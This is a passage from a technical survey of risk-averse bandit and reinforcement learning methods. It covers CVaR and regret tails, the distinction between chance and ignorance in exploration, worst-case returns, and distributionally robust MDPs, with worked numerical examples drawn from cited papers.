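If one arm is clearly best, U-UCB's total regret is at most of order √T, up to logarithms, for a broad class of criteria that includes CVaR. The guarantee is weaker than log T because the score of the received rewards can differ from the arm's true score even if the learner never makes a mistake. Gamble, which pays 0.8 with probability 0.9 and otherwise nothing, has a CVaR of 0 at τ = 0.1. But the worst tenth of 100 pulls averages 0.095 in expectation, because some runs contain fewer than ten zeros, and for 10,000 pulls the average is still 0.0096.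 This discrepancy shrinks only as 1/√T, so its contribution to total regret, which is T times as large, grows as √T. If the distributions have no gap in possible payoffs at the threshold, such as gamble's gap between 0 and 0.8, the guarantee improves to order log T.

### When the best rule mixes arms

Mixing arms with different means adds variance, so a learner whose objective penalizes variance should settle on one arm. If the objective favors variety, the learner should mix arms instead. Tatlı, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Bandits*, illustrate this with the Gini deviation, which is half the average absolute difference between two independently drawn rewards. For a coin that pays 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, it equals p(1 − p).

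Suppose the learner wants to maximise this measure and has two coins, which give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and a reward of 0 otherwise. Each coin scores 0.09 on its own, but using them equally often gives a reward of 1 half the time and scores 0.25, the highest possible value. An engineer who needs a test set with equal numbers of successes and failures might want this mix.

The learner now has to find the best proportions in which to pull the arms, rather than a single best arm. One of Tatlı and colleagues' algorithms first pulls every arm equally often to estimate each arm's whole payoff distribution. It then calculates the score of every mixture on a fine grid and chooses later pulls so that the overall proportions match the best mixture. How long it should explore depends on how close the mixtures' scores are, which the learner wouldn't normally know in advance.

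Most familiar risk criteria don't require mixing arms. For rewards of 0 or 1, Tatlı and colleagues list a single arm as optimal for the mean and CVaR, and a mixture of arms as optimal for several measures of spread.

### Rare runs with enormous regret

Risk can also apply to regret itself, which compares the learner with the best arm and so doesn't count bad luck when the learner chose that arm. A website that runs thousands of tests a year can tolerate a few very bad results if its average regret is low, but a hospital that runs a single trial has more reason to care about how often an algorithm fails badly.

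Fan and Glynn study algorithms whose expected regret grows as slowly as possible on every problem in the class they are designed for. They prove that, for many kinds of continuous rewards, including normally distributed ones, the probability of a regret above x is roughly

P(regret > x) ≈ 1/x

for large x, up to a constant fraction of T. A loss ten times as large is then only about ten times less likely. If the probability fell more slowly, for example as 1/x^0.9, expected regret would grow as a power of T, so these algorithms have about the heaviest tail that logarithmic expected regret allows. The average squared regret grows roughly in proportion to T rather than (log T)².

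Large regret almost always starts with unluckily low first rewards from the best arm. The learner then pulls that arm only about log T more times, so it can underestimate the arm for the rest of the run. Overrating an inferior arm is much less dangerous, because the learner keeps pulling it and soon corrects the mistake.

Suppose two arms have normal noise of variance 1 and their means differ by 0.2. If the best arm's observed average is z below the other arm's mean, the learner gives it about 2 ln T/z² pulls. The probability of such a poor average over so many pulls is roughly

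T^(−(z + 0.2)²/z²).

Over a million rounds, the best arm could average 1 below the other over 28 pulls, with a probability of roughly 1 in 440 million, or 3 below over three pulls, with a probability of about 1 in 7 million. A few terrible rewards are therefore more likely to cause disaster than a longer run of moderately poor ones. As T grows, even more extreme bad luck becomes relevant and the exponent approaches −1.

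Rewards of 0 or 1 are safer because their average can't fall below 0. For means of 0.7 and 0.5, the exponent is ln 0.3/ln 0.5 = 1.74, so the probability falls roughly as 1/x^1.74. But for means of 0.71 and 0.70, the exponent is only 1.03, which is almost as bad as for normal rewards.

The heavy tail also means that even small errors in an algorithm's assumptions can make expected regret grow faster. If an algorithm designed for normal rewards uses half their true variance, the probability of a regret above x falls only as 1/√x, and expected regret grows roughly as √T instead of log T. Correlation between successive rewards can have a similar effect. If each reward carries over half of the previous reward's deviation from the mean, expected regret grows at least roughly as T^(2/3), even if the algorithm uses the correct variance.

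### Paying for a lighter tail

Exploring more reduces this risk. Fan and Glynn show that exploring 1 + b times as much changes the tail of the regret distribution from 1/x to 1/x^(1+b) or better. With b = 1, expected regret roughly doubles, but the probability of regret above 10,000 falls from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million, ignoring slower-growing factors. Doubling exploration also keeps the tail at about 1/x if the true variance is twice what the algorithm assumes.

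A fixed multiple still leaves the probability falling as a power of x. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023), in *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, work out what it takes to make it fall exponentially. Suppose a learner accepts an expected regret of order T^β on each fixed problem, where β is greater than 0. If it knows T in advance, the best achievable probability of a regret above x is about

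e^(−T^β),

up to constants and logarithms in the exponent, for any x larger than about T^β. The best arm would now have to look bad for about T^β pulls instead of log T.

With β = 1/4 and a million rounds, T^β is about 32, compared with 14 for ln T. The probability of very large regret is then around 1 in 50 trillion, ignoring constants. A hospital might readily accept this trade.

If the learner doesn't know T, the probability rises to about e^(−x^β). For a regret of 10,000, this is e^(−10), or 1 in 22,000. The learner has to start committing to an arm without knowing how many rounds remain, so it can make a lasting mistake after relatively little exploration. Fixing the length of a trial in advance can therefore make a large regret much less likely.

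Simchi-Levi and colleagues liken minimising only expected regret to choosing a portfolio only by its expected return. Their results show how much expected regret must increase to reduce the risk of a large loss by a given amount, but someone still has to decide how much of that risk to accept.

### The worst runs in problems with several steps

Learning in an MDP can also go wrong because the environment happens to be difficult. Bongole, Zamani and colleagues (2026) account for this in *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes*. They draw an MDP at random, let an algorithm learn in it for K episodes, and average the total regret over the worst fraction τ of all such runs. This measure would suit a company that installs the same learning system in many warehouses and worries about the 5% where it does worst.

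The bounds apply to the least favourable probability distribution over MDPs. For the upper bound, Bongole and colleagues use a version of UCB-VI with a variance-based bonus. In any MDP, its regret exceeds a known limit with probability at most δ, and the limit grows only with powers of ln(1/δ). Since regret can never exceed KH, the average over the worst fraction τ is at most

limit + KHδ/τ.

Setting δ = τ/(KH) makes the second term equal to 1. The leading term of the resulting bound is of order

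H√(SAK) · ln(1/τ),

up to logarithms that don't involve τ.

The lower bound uses three states. In the starting state, every action but one leads to a good or a bad state with equal probability, and the remaining action has a slightly higher chance of reaching the good one. The good state gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step and the bad state gives nothing. The authors make the advantage of the special action just small enough that the learner misses it in at least half the episodes with probability at least τ. For τ below 1/4 and large K, this forces an average regret in the worst runs of at least order

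H√(AK · ln(1/(4τ))).

For a fixed number of states S, the bounds have the same powers of H, A and K but differ by a factor of √ln(1/τ), which is only 1.7 at τ = 0.05 and 2.6 at τ = 0.001. The upper bound also grows as √S, while the lower bound doesn't depend on S, so the gap widens as the number of states increases.

The dependence on τ is much weaker than when policies are judged by the CVaR of their returns. In that case regret grows as 1/√τ, because the learner has to estimate rare outcomes to know which policy is best. Under this criterion the best policy is still the one with the highest mean, and the learner only has to avoid getting stuck with a worse one.

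The upper bound is still far from practical. With 3 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and τ = 0.05, its constants and lower-order terms are so large that it exceeds the maximum possible regret until about 1.6 billion episodes. After 10,000 episodes, the lower bound shows that the worst 5% of runs must lose at least 330 on average, but the upper bound still allows the maximum regret.

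## Caution about chance and caution about ignorance

A learner can do badly because its environment is worse than it expected, or because it is unlucky in an environment it knows well. More data would reduce its ignorance but would not remove the chance. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) gives the example of an automated taxi service. Each morning, the navigation system has to learn which roads are busy as its cars use them. However much it learns, a car may still hit a run of red lights. Many papers call ignorance "epistemic" uncertainty and chance "aleatoric" uncertainty.

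The difference between chance and ignorance matters for exploration because trying an action reduces only ignorance. Suppose one machine pays 0.9 or 0.3 with equal probability, independently on each pull. Another always pays the same amount, which is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3. The first pull carries the same risk on both machines. After that pull, the player knows what the constant machine will pay, but can't predict the random one any better than before. Over ten pulls, the random machine pays around 6 in total because good and bad pulls partly cancel, while the constant machine pays either 9 or 3.

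### One unknown machine

Suppose the learner has ten rounds and can choose between this unknown but constant machine and a known one that always pays 0.5. If it tries the unknown machine once and then uses the better of the two, it earns 10 × 0.9 = 9.0 if the machine is good and 0.3 + 9 × 0.5 = 4.8 if it is bad. If it never tries the unknown machine, it earns 5.0.

| Criterion | Try once, then choose | Never try | Better plan |
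|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | 6.9 | 5.0 | Try |
| Worst total | 4.8 | 5.0 | Never try |
| Largest regret | 0.2 | 4.0 | Try |
| CVaR of the total, τ = 0.05 | 4.8 | 5.0 | Never try |
| CVaR of the total, τ = 0.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | Try |

**Expected total.** This criterion assumes that the learner knows the odds and that a possible gain can make up for an equally likely loss of the same size. Trying the unknown machine is an easy choice here, since even a single pull pays 0.6 on average. *Why wait?* (2026) analyses a harder case, in which the first pull loses money on average. Exploring is then worthwhile if the expected gain on all later pulls exceeds the expected loss on the first. With ten rounds, the unknown machine is worth trying if its chance of being good is above about 4.8%. The obvious objections are that the learner receives one actual total rather than the average, and that the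 odds it uses may be little more than a guess.

A learner that follows the maximin rule chooses the action with the highest worst-case total. This is reasonable if it needs a total of 5.0 to keep running and trying the machine could leave it with 4.8. But a longer horizon never changes its decision, because its worst total over N rounds is 0.5N − 0.2 if it tries the machine and 0.5N if it doesn't. Over a million rounds, it gives up a possible gain of 400,000 to avoid a possible loss of 0.2, even if the machine has only a one-in-a-million chance of being bad. Robust MDPs apply this rule to whole environments.

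**Largest regret.** Regret here is the gap between the learner's total and the best total possible with the machine it actually faces. Trying a bad machine loses 0.2, while ignoring a good one loses 4.0, so a learner that minimises its largest regret tries the machine. This rule avoids maximin's extreme caution but ignores probabilities, so the learner would try the machine even if it had only a one-in-a-million chance of being good.

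The learner's choice can also depend on an option it doesn't take. Suppose the learner could instead accept a ticket that pays 10 if the machine is bad and nothing if it is good. The largest regrets are now 9.0 for the ticket, 5.2 for trying the machine and 5.0 for never trying it, so the learner never tries the machine, though it would have without the offer.

**CVaR of the total** uses the odds but gives extra weight to bad results. If τ is 0.5 or less, the worst fraction τ of cases contains only bad machines, so trying scores 4.8. For larger τ, trying scores 9 − 2.1/τ, which exceeds 5.0 when τ is above 0.525. A longer horizon lowers this threshold, but never below 0.5.

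If the machine is bad with probability p, the threshold for ten rounds is 1.05p. A learner with τ = 0.05 therefore tries a machine that has a 4% chance of being bad but not one that has a 5% chance, so its choice depends heavily on a prior probability that someone may have made up.

The earlier CVaR algorithms would try the unknown machine, because they measure regret by the CVaR of each policy they play. Given its type, each machine pays a constant amount, so neither has a bad tail, and an optimistic learner would assume that the unknown one always pays 0.9.

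### Does caution reduce exploration?

Aversion to ignorance often reduces exploration. *Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem* (Pourbabaee, 2021) studies a choice between a familiar arm and one whose payoff distribution is ambiguous. The more the decision maker dislikes ambiguity, the more confident she must be that the unfamiliar arm is good before she tries it. If she also has a separate, unambiguous source of information about that arm, she must be even more confident.

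Aversion to chance can have the opposite effect. In *A Note on Optimal Experimentation under Risk Aversion* (Novák and Willems, 2018), a safe arm makes random payments of a known size at a known average rate. An unknown arm makes payments of a different size if it is good and none if it is bad. The decision maker's utility from each payment rises more slowly as the payment grows, so she prefers many small payments to a few large ones with the same total.

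Suppose that, on average, the safe arm pays 1 once per day and the unknown arm, if good, pays 0.25 eight times per day. With a discount rate of 1 per day, Novák and Willems's formula implies that a risk-neutral player should try the unknown arm if it has more than a 10% chance of being good. For a risk-averse player who values each payment at its square root, the threshold falls to 3.6%. Risk aversion raises the threshold if a good arm makes larger payments than the safe one. For example, if a good arm pays 4 once per day, the threshold is 14% for the risk-neutral player and 33% for the risk-averse player.

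Novák and Willems explain the surprising case partly by saying that exploring reduces future risk, but the preference for small, frequent payments seems to matter more. When the payments are the same size, risk aversion has no effect on the threshold, even though exploring still provides information. The player also isn't averse to ignorance as such, because her utility function applies to each payment rather than to her total.

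### Refusing free information

In the ten-round example, the maximin learner refuses to risk 0.2, but it would not object to a free inspection of the machine, after which it would earn 9.0 or 5.0. More generally, free information never lowers the expected utility of someone who will use it rationally. In *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, Pettigrew (2024) traces this theorem to a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.

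The theorem can fail for risk-averse agents. Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, gives an example with two lotteries:

| Probability | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of lottery A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Payoff of lottery B | −1 | 4 | 0 |

The agent starts with a lottery's lowest payoff and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of getting at least that much. Lottery A scores 0.28 and lottery B scores 0.14, so the agent prefers A.

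Suppose a free test can show whether the outcome is the one in the last column, where both lotteries pay nothing. If the test rules it out, A scores 1.11 and B scores 1.22, so the agent switches to B. If the test confirms it, the choice makes no difference. Taking the test therefore amounts to choosing B, which the agent currently considers worse than A, so it refuses the test.

An agent that reapplies CVaR partway through an episode changes its plan in the same way. Ye's solution is for the agent to commit to a plan. An agent that can take the test and still stick to A loses nothing by taking it, because evidence only adds to the plans it can follow.

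### Optimism about ignorance, caution about chance

A designer who wants a policy with few bad outcomes, but can tolerate some during learning, can make the agent cautious about chance and optimistic about what it doesn't yet know. The method of Keramati and colleagues does this by moving a probability of c/√n from an action's lowest estimated returns to the highest possible return, where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action and c is a constant. The agent then picks the action whose adjusted distribution has the highest CVaR.

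The machine called gamble pays nothing on 10% of pulls and 0.8 on the rest. Let c = 0.5 and τ = 0.1. If 4 of the first 40 pulls pay nothing, the adjustment removes most of those zeros and gives a CVaR of about 0.63, so the learner prefers gamble to the machine that always pays 0.5. If 10 of 100 pulls pay nothing, the adjusted CVaR is only 0.40, and the learner goes back to the steady machine. The optimistic adjustment shrinks as n grows, so the unchanging chance of getting nothing eventually determines the choice.

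Keramati and colleagues tested the method in three simulated problems with τ = 0.25. One was a chain of 25 states in which the agent decides whether to replace a machine. Keeping the machine to the end is cheapest on average, but the final cost varies a lot. The optimistic method quickly reached the best possible CVaR. In a simulation of HIV treatment, it also learned faster than two methods that explore by taking random actions.

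In a simulation of type 1 diabetes, Keramati and colleagues tuned the method on one virtual patient and tested it on three others. The share of training episodes with dangerously high or low blood sugar fell from 11.2% with random exploration to 4.2% with the method for one patient, from 2.3% to 1.4% for another, and from 3.3% to 1.7% for the third. The method doesn't deliberately avoid danger while learning, so it probably reduced harm by finding a good policy sooner. They recommend it where bad outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic.

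### Caution about both

Rigter and colleagues instead apply CVaR to the agent's total reward, so that it covers both the agent's ignorance of the environment and the chance within it. The agent starts with a prior probability for each possible environment and updates these probabilities as it acts. Its plan is "Bayes-adaptive", meaning that it takes into account what the agent might learn.

Rigter and colleagues show that this is equivalent to maximising expected reward against an adversary. The adversary can raise the probability of bad environments, of bad luck within them, or both, but it can't multiply the probability of any course of events by more than 1/τ. With τ = 0.5, the adversary can double the probability that the unknown machine is bad from 50% to 100%, so the agent doesn't try it. With τ = 0.6, the adversary can raise that probability only to 83%, so trying the machine is worthwhile.

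Their planning algorithm searches a tree of possible actions, adversary moves and observations. One test was a betting game in which the agent starts with 10 units of money and can place up to six bets. It doesn't know its probability of winning, but its prior makes the average probability 10/11. The table shows the results over 2,000 games:

| Agent maximises | Mean final money | Average of the worst 20% | Average of the worst 3% |
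|---|---|---|---|
| Expected money | 59.4 | 17.1 | 0 |
| CVaR, τ = 0.2 | 46.8 | 20.1 | 0 |
| CVaR, τ = 0.03 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The most cautious agent hardly bets at all, even though the game is probably very favourable and the agent would learn a lot from a one-unit bet. The first bet loses with probability 1/11, or about 9%, so the worst 3% of games could all begin with a loss.

In the same experiment, Rigter and colleagues also ran an older CVaR method that treated ignorance as chance by assuming the probability of winning was exactly its average, 10/11. With τ = 0.03, this agent lost everything in the worst 3% of games. If each bet were won independently with probability 10/11, six losses in a row would happen about once in 1.8 million games. Under the actual prior, the probability of six losses in a row is 1.9%, because an agent that keeps losing probably has a low chance of winning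 the next bet too.

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two kinds of caution. They first average the return within each possible environment, which removes chance, and then apply entropic risk to these averages:

(1/β) log Σ (probability of environment) × exp(β × expected return there).

An agent with a negative β is averse only to ignorance. It treats the random machine as if it always paid 0.6. It may still try the unknown machine, which scores 5.48 over ten rounds at β = −1, compared with 5.0 for the known one. It avoids the unknown machine only when β is below about −3.5.

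Eriksson and Dimitrakakis conclude that risk-averse agents explore less, but their evidence is weak. In a small grid world, risk-averse and risk-neutral agents behaved almost identically, and the clearest difference was that risk-seeking agents explored too much. In a follow-up, Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2020) tested agents on a chain of states that either stayed fixed or changed each episode. All the methods found the same policy in the fixed chain, where agents' ignorance fades, but only the method averse to ignorance found a good cautious policy in the changing one.

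### Learning only from failures

Agents that use neural networks can also fail more simply, by trying the right actions without learning from the results. A policy gradient method runs a batch of episodes and adjusts the network to make actions that led to higher returns more likely. The usual CVaR version learns only from the worst fraction τ of the batch, so with 400 episodes and τ = 0.05, it discards 380 of them.

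In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) call the consequence "blindness to success". They tested it in a maze where the agent loses a point per step, up to 32, and gains 16 for reaching the target. The short route passes through a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points from the agent. The long route avoids the guard and has the higher CVaR.

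During training, the agent took the long route in up to half the episodes of a batch, but none of these episodes were in the worst 5%. In most of the worst 5%, the agent reached neither the guard nor the target, so the return was −32 each time. Because these returns were identical, they gave the method no signal about which actions to make more likely, and it stopped learning.

Greenberg and colleagues prove that such a failure can be almost permanent. If a quarter of a policy's episodes tie for the lowest return, and the method learns from the worst 5% of each batch of 400, its chance of escaping within a million updates is less than one in 10 million. Larger batches make escape even less likely, because the worst 5% are then more likely to all be tied episodes.

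Their solution, CeSoR, starts with τ = 1, so the agent learns from every episode, and lowers τ to its target over the first 80% of training. It also makes the guard appear more often and charge more during training, and corrects for this when updating the policy. Both changes were necessary in the maze. The agent learned the short route when only τ was changed, and it still ignored its successes when only the guard was changed. In a driving simulation with τ = 0.01, CeSoR reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the other methods. However, the designer must be able to control the training conditions, which is much easier in a simulator than on a real road.

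### Optimistic exploration with neural networks

McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that must maximise reward while keeping the CVaR of a separate cost below a limit. Their method, ORAC, trains several networks to predict the same quantities and uses disagreement between them as a measure of ignorance:

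1. It averages two predictions of an action's reward and adds a bonus that grows with their disagreement.
2. It predicts the whole distribution of costs with several networks, and lowers each part of the distribution where they disagree.
3. It averages the highest costs in this optimistic distribution, so the agent remains cautious about chance.
4. It shifts the agent's next action towards higher optimistic reward and lower optimistic cost, giving cost more weight when it exceeds the limit.

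The size of this shift falls to zero by the end of training. McCarthy and colleagues tested ORAC in a version of the guarded maze with a cost limit of 5 and τ = 0.05. The short route costs 20 if a guard is present and 2 otherwise, while the long route always costs 4. The short route therefore meets the limit on average but not in the worst 5% of episodes. They compared ORAC with WCSAC, the cautious method on which it is based, in ten training runs per setting:

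| Probability of a guard | Runs that found the long route, WCSAC | Runs that found the long route, ORAC |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 10% | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Failed WCSAC runs often took neither route. McCarthy and colleagues think WCSAC overestimated the cost of the long route and so explored it too little. Optimism helped here, although the researchers had also placed a small reward in a corner of the maze to draw agents towards the long route.

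The evidence from more complex tasks is less convincing. In one robot navigation task, ORAC's average reward was 34.2 and WCSAC's was 33.8, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. In a simulation of a building's energy use, ORAC scored −1,299 and WCSAC −1,418, but the ranges again overlapped. ORAC also doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay within the cost limit during training.

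### Why networks confuse chance and ignorance

A network that predicts the distribution of an action's returns can predict the same distribution for the random machine and the unknown one, with returns of 0.9 and 0.3 equally likely. An agent that seeks wide distributions will keep pulling the random machine long after it has nothing left to learn from it, while an agent that avoids them may never try the unknown machine, although one pull would remove all the uncertainty. Keramati and colleagues mention an earlier method that used the spread of predicted returns to guide exploration, but only in deterministic environments, where chance can't contribute to the spread.

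Tables make the distinction easier because the learner can count how often it has tried each action. For problems where states rarely repeat, Keramati and colleagues replace the count with an estimate from a second network, which learns how common each state and action is in the data. If one more observation would change that network's prediction a lot, the agent treats the action as unfamiliar. ORAC instead uses disagreement between networks, but networks trained on the same data can make similar wrong predictions about a situation missing from that data.

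Simple learners can also undervalue an action because of a few unlucky results. *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (2022) shows that ε-greedy, which usually picks the action with the best average so far and occasionally picks one at random, prefers less variable actions even when their means are equal. After a few unlucky results from a variable action, the learner rarely tries it again, so the underestimate lasts. It corrects an overestimate sooner because it keeps choosing that action.

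## The worst outcome and the worst environment

"Worst case" can mean the lowest return that a policy could produce in one environment, or its lowest expected return across a set of environments. These can favour different options. Suppose the machine called steady always pays 0.5, and the machine called gamble pays 0.8 with probability 0.9 and otherwise nothing. Gamble might also be worn, in which case it pays only 80% of the time. Gamble's worst outcome is 0, so a player who judges machines by their worst outcome prefers steady. But gamble pays 0.64 on average even when worn, so a player who judges machines by their worst environment prefers gamble.

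### The lowest possible return

Matthias Heger studied the worst-outcome criterion for reinforcement learning in 1994. It is the limit of iterated CVaR as τ approaches 0, and Du and colleagues call the task of learning it Worst Path reinforcement learning. The Bellman equation becomes

score of an action = its reward + the lowest value of any next state that can follow.

The formula contains no probabilities, so the learner needs to know which transitions are possible but not how often they happen.

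Du and colleagues' algorithm, MaxWP, applies this formula to the next states it has observed so far and picks the action with the highest score. It has no exploration bonus, but unlike a greedy learner that maximises the mean, it can't get stuck after a few unlucky rewards. Every outcome it has seen is possible, so the worst of them can't be worse than the true worst case. Its estimates are therefore never too low, and it keeps returning to an action whose score is too high until the missing bad outcome occurs.

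Suppose the learner has pulled steady and gamble once each, and gamble returned 0.8. The learner keeps pulling gamble until it first returns zero, which takes about ten pulls on average. Each of these pulls adds 0.5 to the regret, because the worst outcome is 0.5 for steady and 0 for gamble. The learner then switches to steady permanently, so its expected regret stays at about 5 however many rounds follow. If the arms are judged by their mean reward instead, regret keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

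The constant can still be enormous. If gamble failed once in a million pulls, the expected regret would be about 500,000. In an MDP, the learner must also reach the state where the bad outcome can happen. Du and colleagues' upper bound adds up, over all states and actions, terms of order

H/(v·p),

times a logarithm that doesn't depend on K. Here v is the smallest nonzero probability with which any policy tries that action in that state during an episode, and p is the smallest nonzero probability of any next state. If v is 0.01 and p is 0.001, the learner may need about 100,000 episodes to see the transition once. A lower bound contains the same product v·p, so no algorithm can avoid this dependence.

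This is compatible with the earlier result that no sample size fixed in advance is enough to learn the worst outcome, because v and p are properties of the environment that the learner isn't given. MaxWP eventually stops making mistakes, but it can't detect when it has stopped. Du and colleagues leave open how a learner could determine that it has found the best policy.

The criterion also gives little guidance when disaster is always possible. If every way of driving to work carries some chance of a fatal crash, however small, then every policy has the same worst return, and the learner has no reason to prefer careful driving.

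### A set of possible environments

A robust MDP keeps the probabilities but allows for errors in them. The usual motivation is a robot that trains in a simulator and then works in the real world, where floors are more slippery and motors are weaker. The designer specifies an uncertainty set, which contains the training environment and others close to it. A policy's robust value is its lowest expected return in any environment in the set.

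*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measures closeness by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. With a radius of ρ = 0.1, the worst environment can move up to 0.1 of probability from good next states to bad ones. The assumption that it can do this separately for every state and action is called rectangularity, and it lets the learner plan backwards from the last step. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) notes that finding the best robust policy can be computationally intractable without rectangularity.

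Robust regret is the robust value of the best robust policy minus that of the policy the learner played, summed over episodes. The learner plays only in the training environment, but robust regret measures how badly each policy would have done in the worst environment, not the rewards the learner receives in training.

### Optimism inside a minimum

Lu and colleagues' algorithm, OPROVI-TV, combines optimism about the data with pessimism about the environment. It estimates the transition probabilities and plans backwards like UCB-VI, but it scores each action differently:

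1. It finds the lowest expected value of the next state over all probabilities within ρ of the estimate.
2. It adds the action's reward and the usual bonus for rarely tried actions. This optimistic score decides which action it plays in training.
3. It repeats the calculation with the bonus subtracted. The gap between the high and low estimates helps to set the size of the bonus.

Suppose that in 8 of 10 attempts an action has led to a state worth 1, and in the other 2 to a state worth 0. With ρ = 0.1, the minimum over environments is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. If the bonus is 0.3, the action scores 1.0, and the learner is likely to try it again. After 1,000 attempts with the same success rate, a bonus proportional to 1/√n has fallen to 0.03, so the score is 0.73. The bonus shrinks as the learner becomes less uncertain about the training environment, but the deduction of 0.1 remains because the learner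 can't tell from training data how deployment will differ.

### States that training never reaches

This works only if training provides data about the states that matter in the worst environment. Consider a robot with three states: road, ice and goal. It starts on the road, has two moves, and receives a reward of 1 if it reaches the goal. In training, the first move always succeeds. If the robot were on the ice, it could steer left or right. One direction would lead to the goal with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.3, but the robot doesn't know which.

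With ρ = 0.1, the robot slides onto the ice in 10% of episodes in the worst environment, and the probability that steering works is also 0.1 lower. The robust value is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98 if the policy steers the right way and 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92 if it doesn't.

The robot never visits the ice in training, so it can't learn the right direction however long it trains. Any rule for choosing, including a random one, loses at least 0.03 per episode on average in one of the two possible worlds. Over a million episodes, that adds up to a robust regret of 30,000. If the robot could choose to start on the ice, a few attempts in each direction would probably show which one is right.

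Lu and colleagues prove the general result with a similar two-state example. For every algorithm, some robust MDP causes regret of at least order ρHK, which grows in proportion to the number of episodes. Making every state reachable in training isn't enough to prevent this. If the robot reached the ice with probability 1/2^H in each episode, it would need about 2^H episodes on average to see it once. An earlier paper had claimed √K regret for training environments where every state is reachable, but Lu and colleagues found an error in its proof.

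Their solution is to assume that the robust value of some state is zero. The robot's world would satisfy this assumption if it also had a pit with no reward and no way out. In the worst environment, the 10% of first moves that fail would then end in the pit, which is worse than the ice. The robust value would be 0.9 however the policy steers on the ice, so the missing information would no longer matter.

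Under this assumption, OPROVI-TV has a regret of at most order

√(min(H, 1/ρ) · H²SAK),

up to logarithms. It finds a policy within ε of the best robust value in about min(H, 1/ρ) · H²SA/ε² episodes. With ρ = 0 this is the familiar SAH³/ε², but with H = 100 and ρ = 0.1 it is only a tenth as many. A larger uncertainty set makes learning easier because the agent falls into the pit with probability ρ at every step of the worst environment. It therefore collects rewards for only about 1/ρ steps, and what happens later hardly affects the robust value.

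The assumption suits problems that contain such a state. Lu and colleagues apply it to a business that orders stock under changing demand, where an emergency state ends all further reward. But the assumption makes learning possible by making some skills irrelevant to the score, so a robot trained under it may still steer the wrong way if the real world has ice and no pit.

### Measuring the mismatch

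*Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures the problem instead of assuming it doesn't occur. Its measure, the supremal visitation ratio C, is based on the probability that a policy visits a state in its worst environment, divided by the probability that it does so in training. C is the largest such ratio over all policies, steps and states. It equals 1 if the environment can't change and is infinite for the original robot. If the robot reached the ice in one training episode out of 1,000, the worst environment would raise this probability to 0.101, and the ratio would be 101.

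He and colleagues' algorithm, ORBIT, is also optimistic and needs no state with zero value. For total variation, its regret is at most of order

√(C · S³AH⁴K)

for large K, up to logarithms. A lower bound of order √(CK) shows that the dependence on C is the best possible. With C = 101, regret is therefore about ten times as large as with C = 1, because the robot rarely gets a chance to practise on the ice. The lower bound includes problems in which C doubles twice with each additional action, so learning can take exponentially long even when C is finite.

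The ratio depends partly on how the designer measures closeness. ORBIT also covers uncertainty sets based on the χ² and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences. The χ² divergence averages the squared relative change in each probability, and the KL divergence averages the logarithm of the relative change. Neither allows a next state that is impossible in training. The table shows how likely a single bad event can become in the worst environment.

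| Probability in training | Total variation, radius 0.1 | KL, radius 0.1 | χ², radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.000001 | 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.0003 |
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

A χ² set therefore allows a much smaller increase in the probability of a very rare event. In *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) conclude that such sets avoid the problem of rarely visited states altogether. For a set of radius σ, they give a regret bound of order √(H⁴(1 + σ)SAK), which doesn't contain C and requires no extra assumptions. They also give a lower bound of the same order.

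The lower bound comes from a problem with three states and a single uncertain transition. In longer problems, small changes can multiply, so the upper bound can't hold in general. Suppose an agent faces 60 fair coin flips in a row. Tails at any point takes it to a safe state with a reward of 1 per step. After 60 heads it reaches a fork, where one action leads to a final reward of 1 and the other to no reward. A χ² set with σ = 1 around a fair coin is just large enough to include a coin that always lands heads. In the worst environment the agent therefore always reaches the fork, and its robust value is 1 or 0 depending on which action it takes there.

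In training, the agent reaches the fork once in about 10^18 episodes. Until then it can only guess, which loses at least 0.5 per episode on average in one of the two possible worlds. Yet according to Ghosh and colleagues' formula, roughly 60 billion episodes are enough to find a policy within 0.25 of the best for this 64-state problem, ignoring constants and logarithms. Adding more flips makes the discrepancy as large as we like. The ratio used by He and colleagues is 2^60 here, which correctly reflects the difficulty. Some limit on the mismatch is therefore necessary for χ² sets too.

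Ghosh and colleagues' bound for KL sets doesn't have this flaw, because it contains a factor of e^(H²). For ten steps, that factor is about 10^43, so the bound is uninformative for any realistic number of episodes. Their algorithms had lower robust regret than both ORBIT and UCB-VI in simulations of a gambling game and a slippery frozen lake, so their bonuses may still be the better choice in small problems where training covers the important states.

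### Larger problems and several agents

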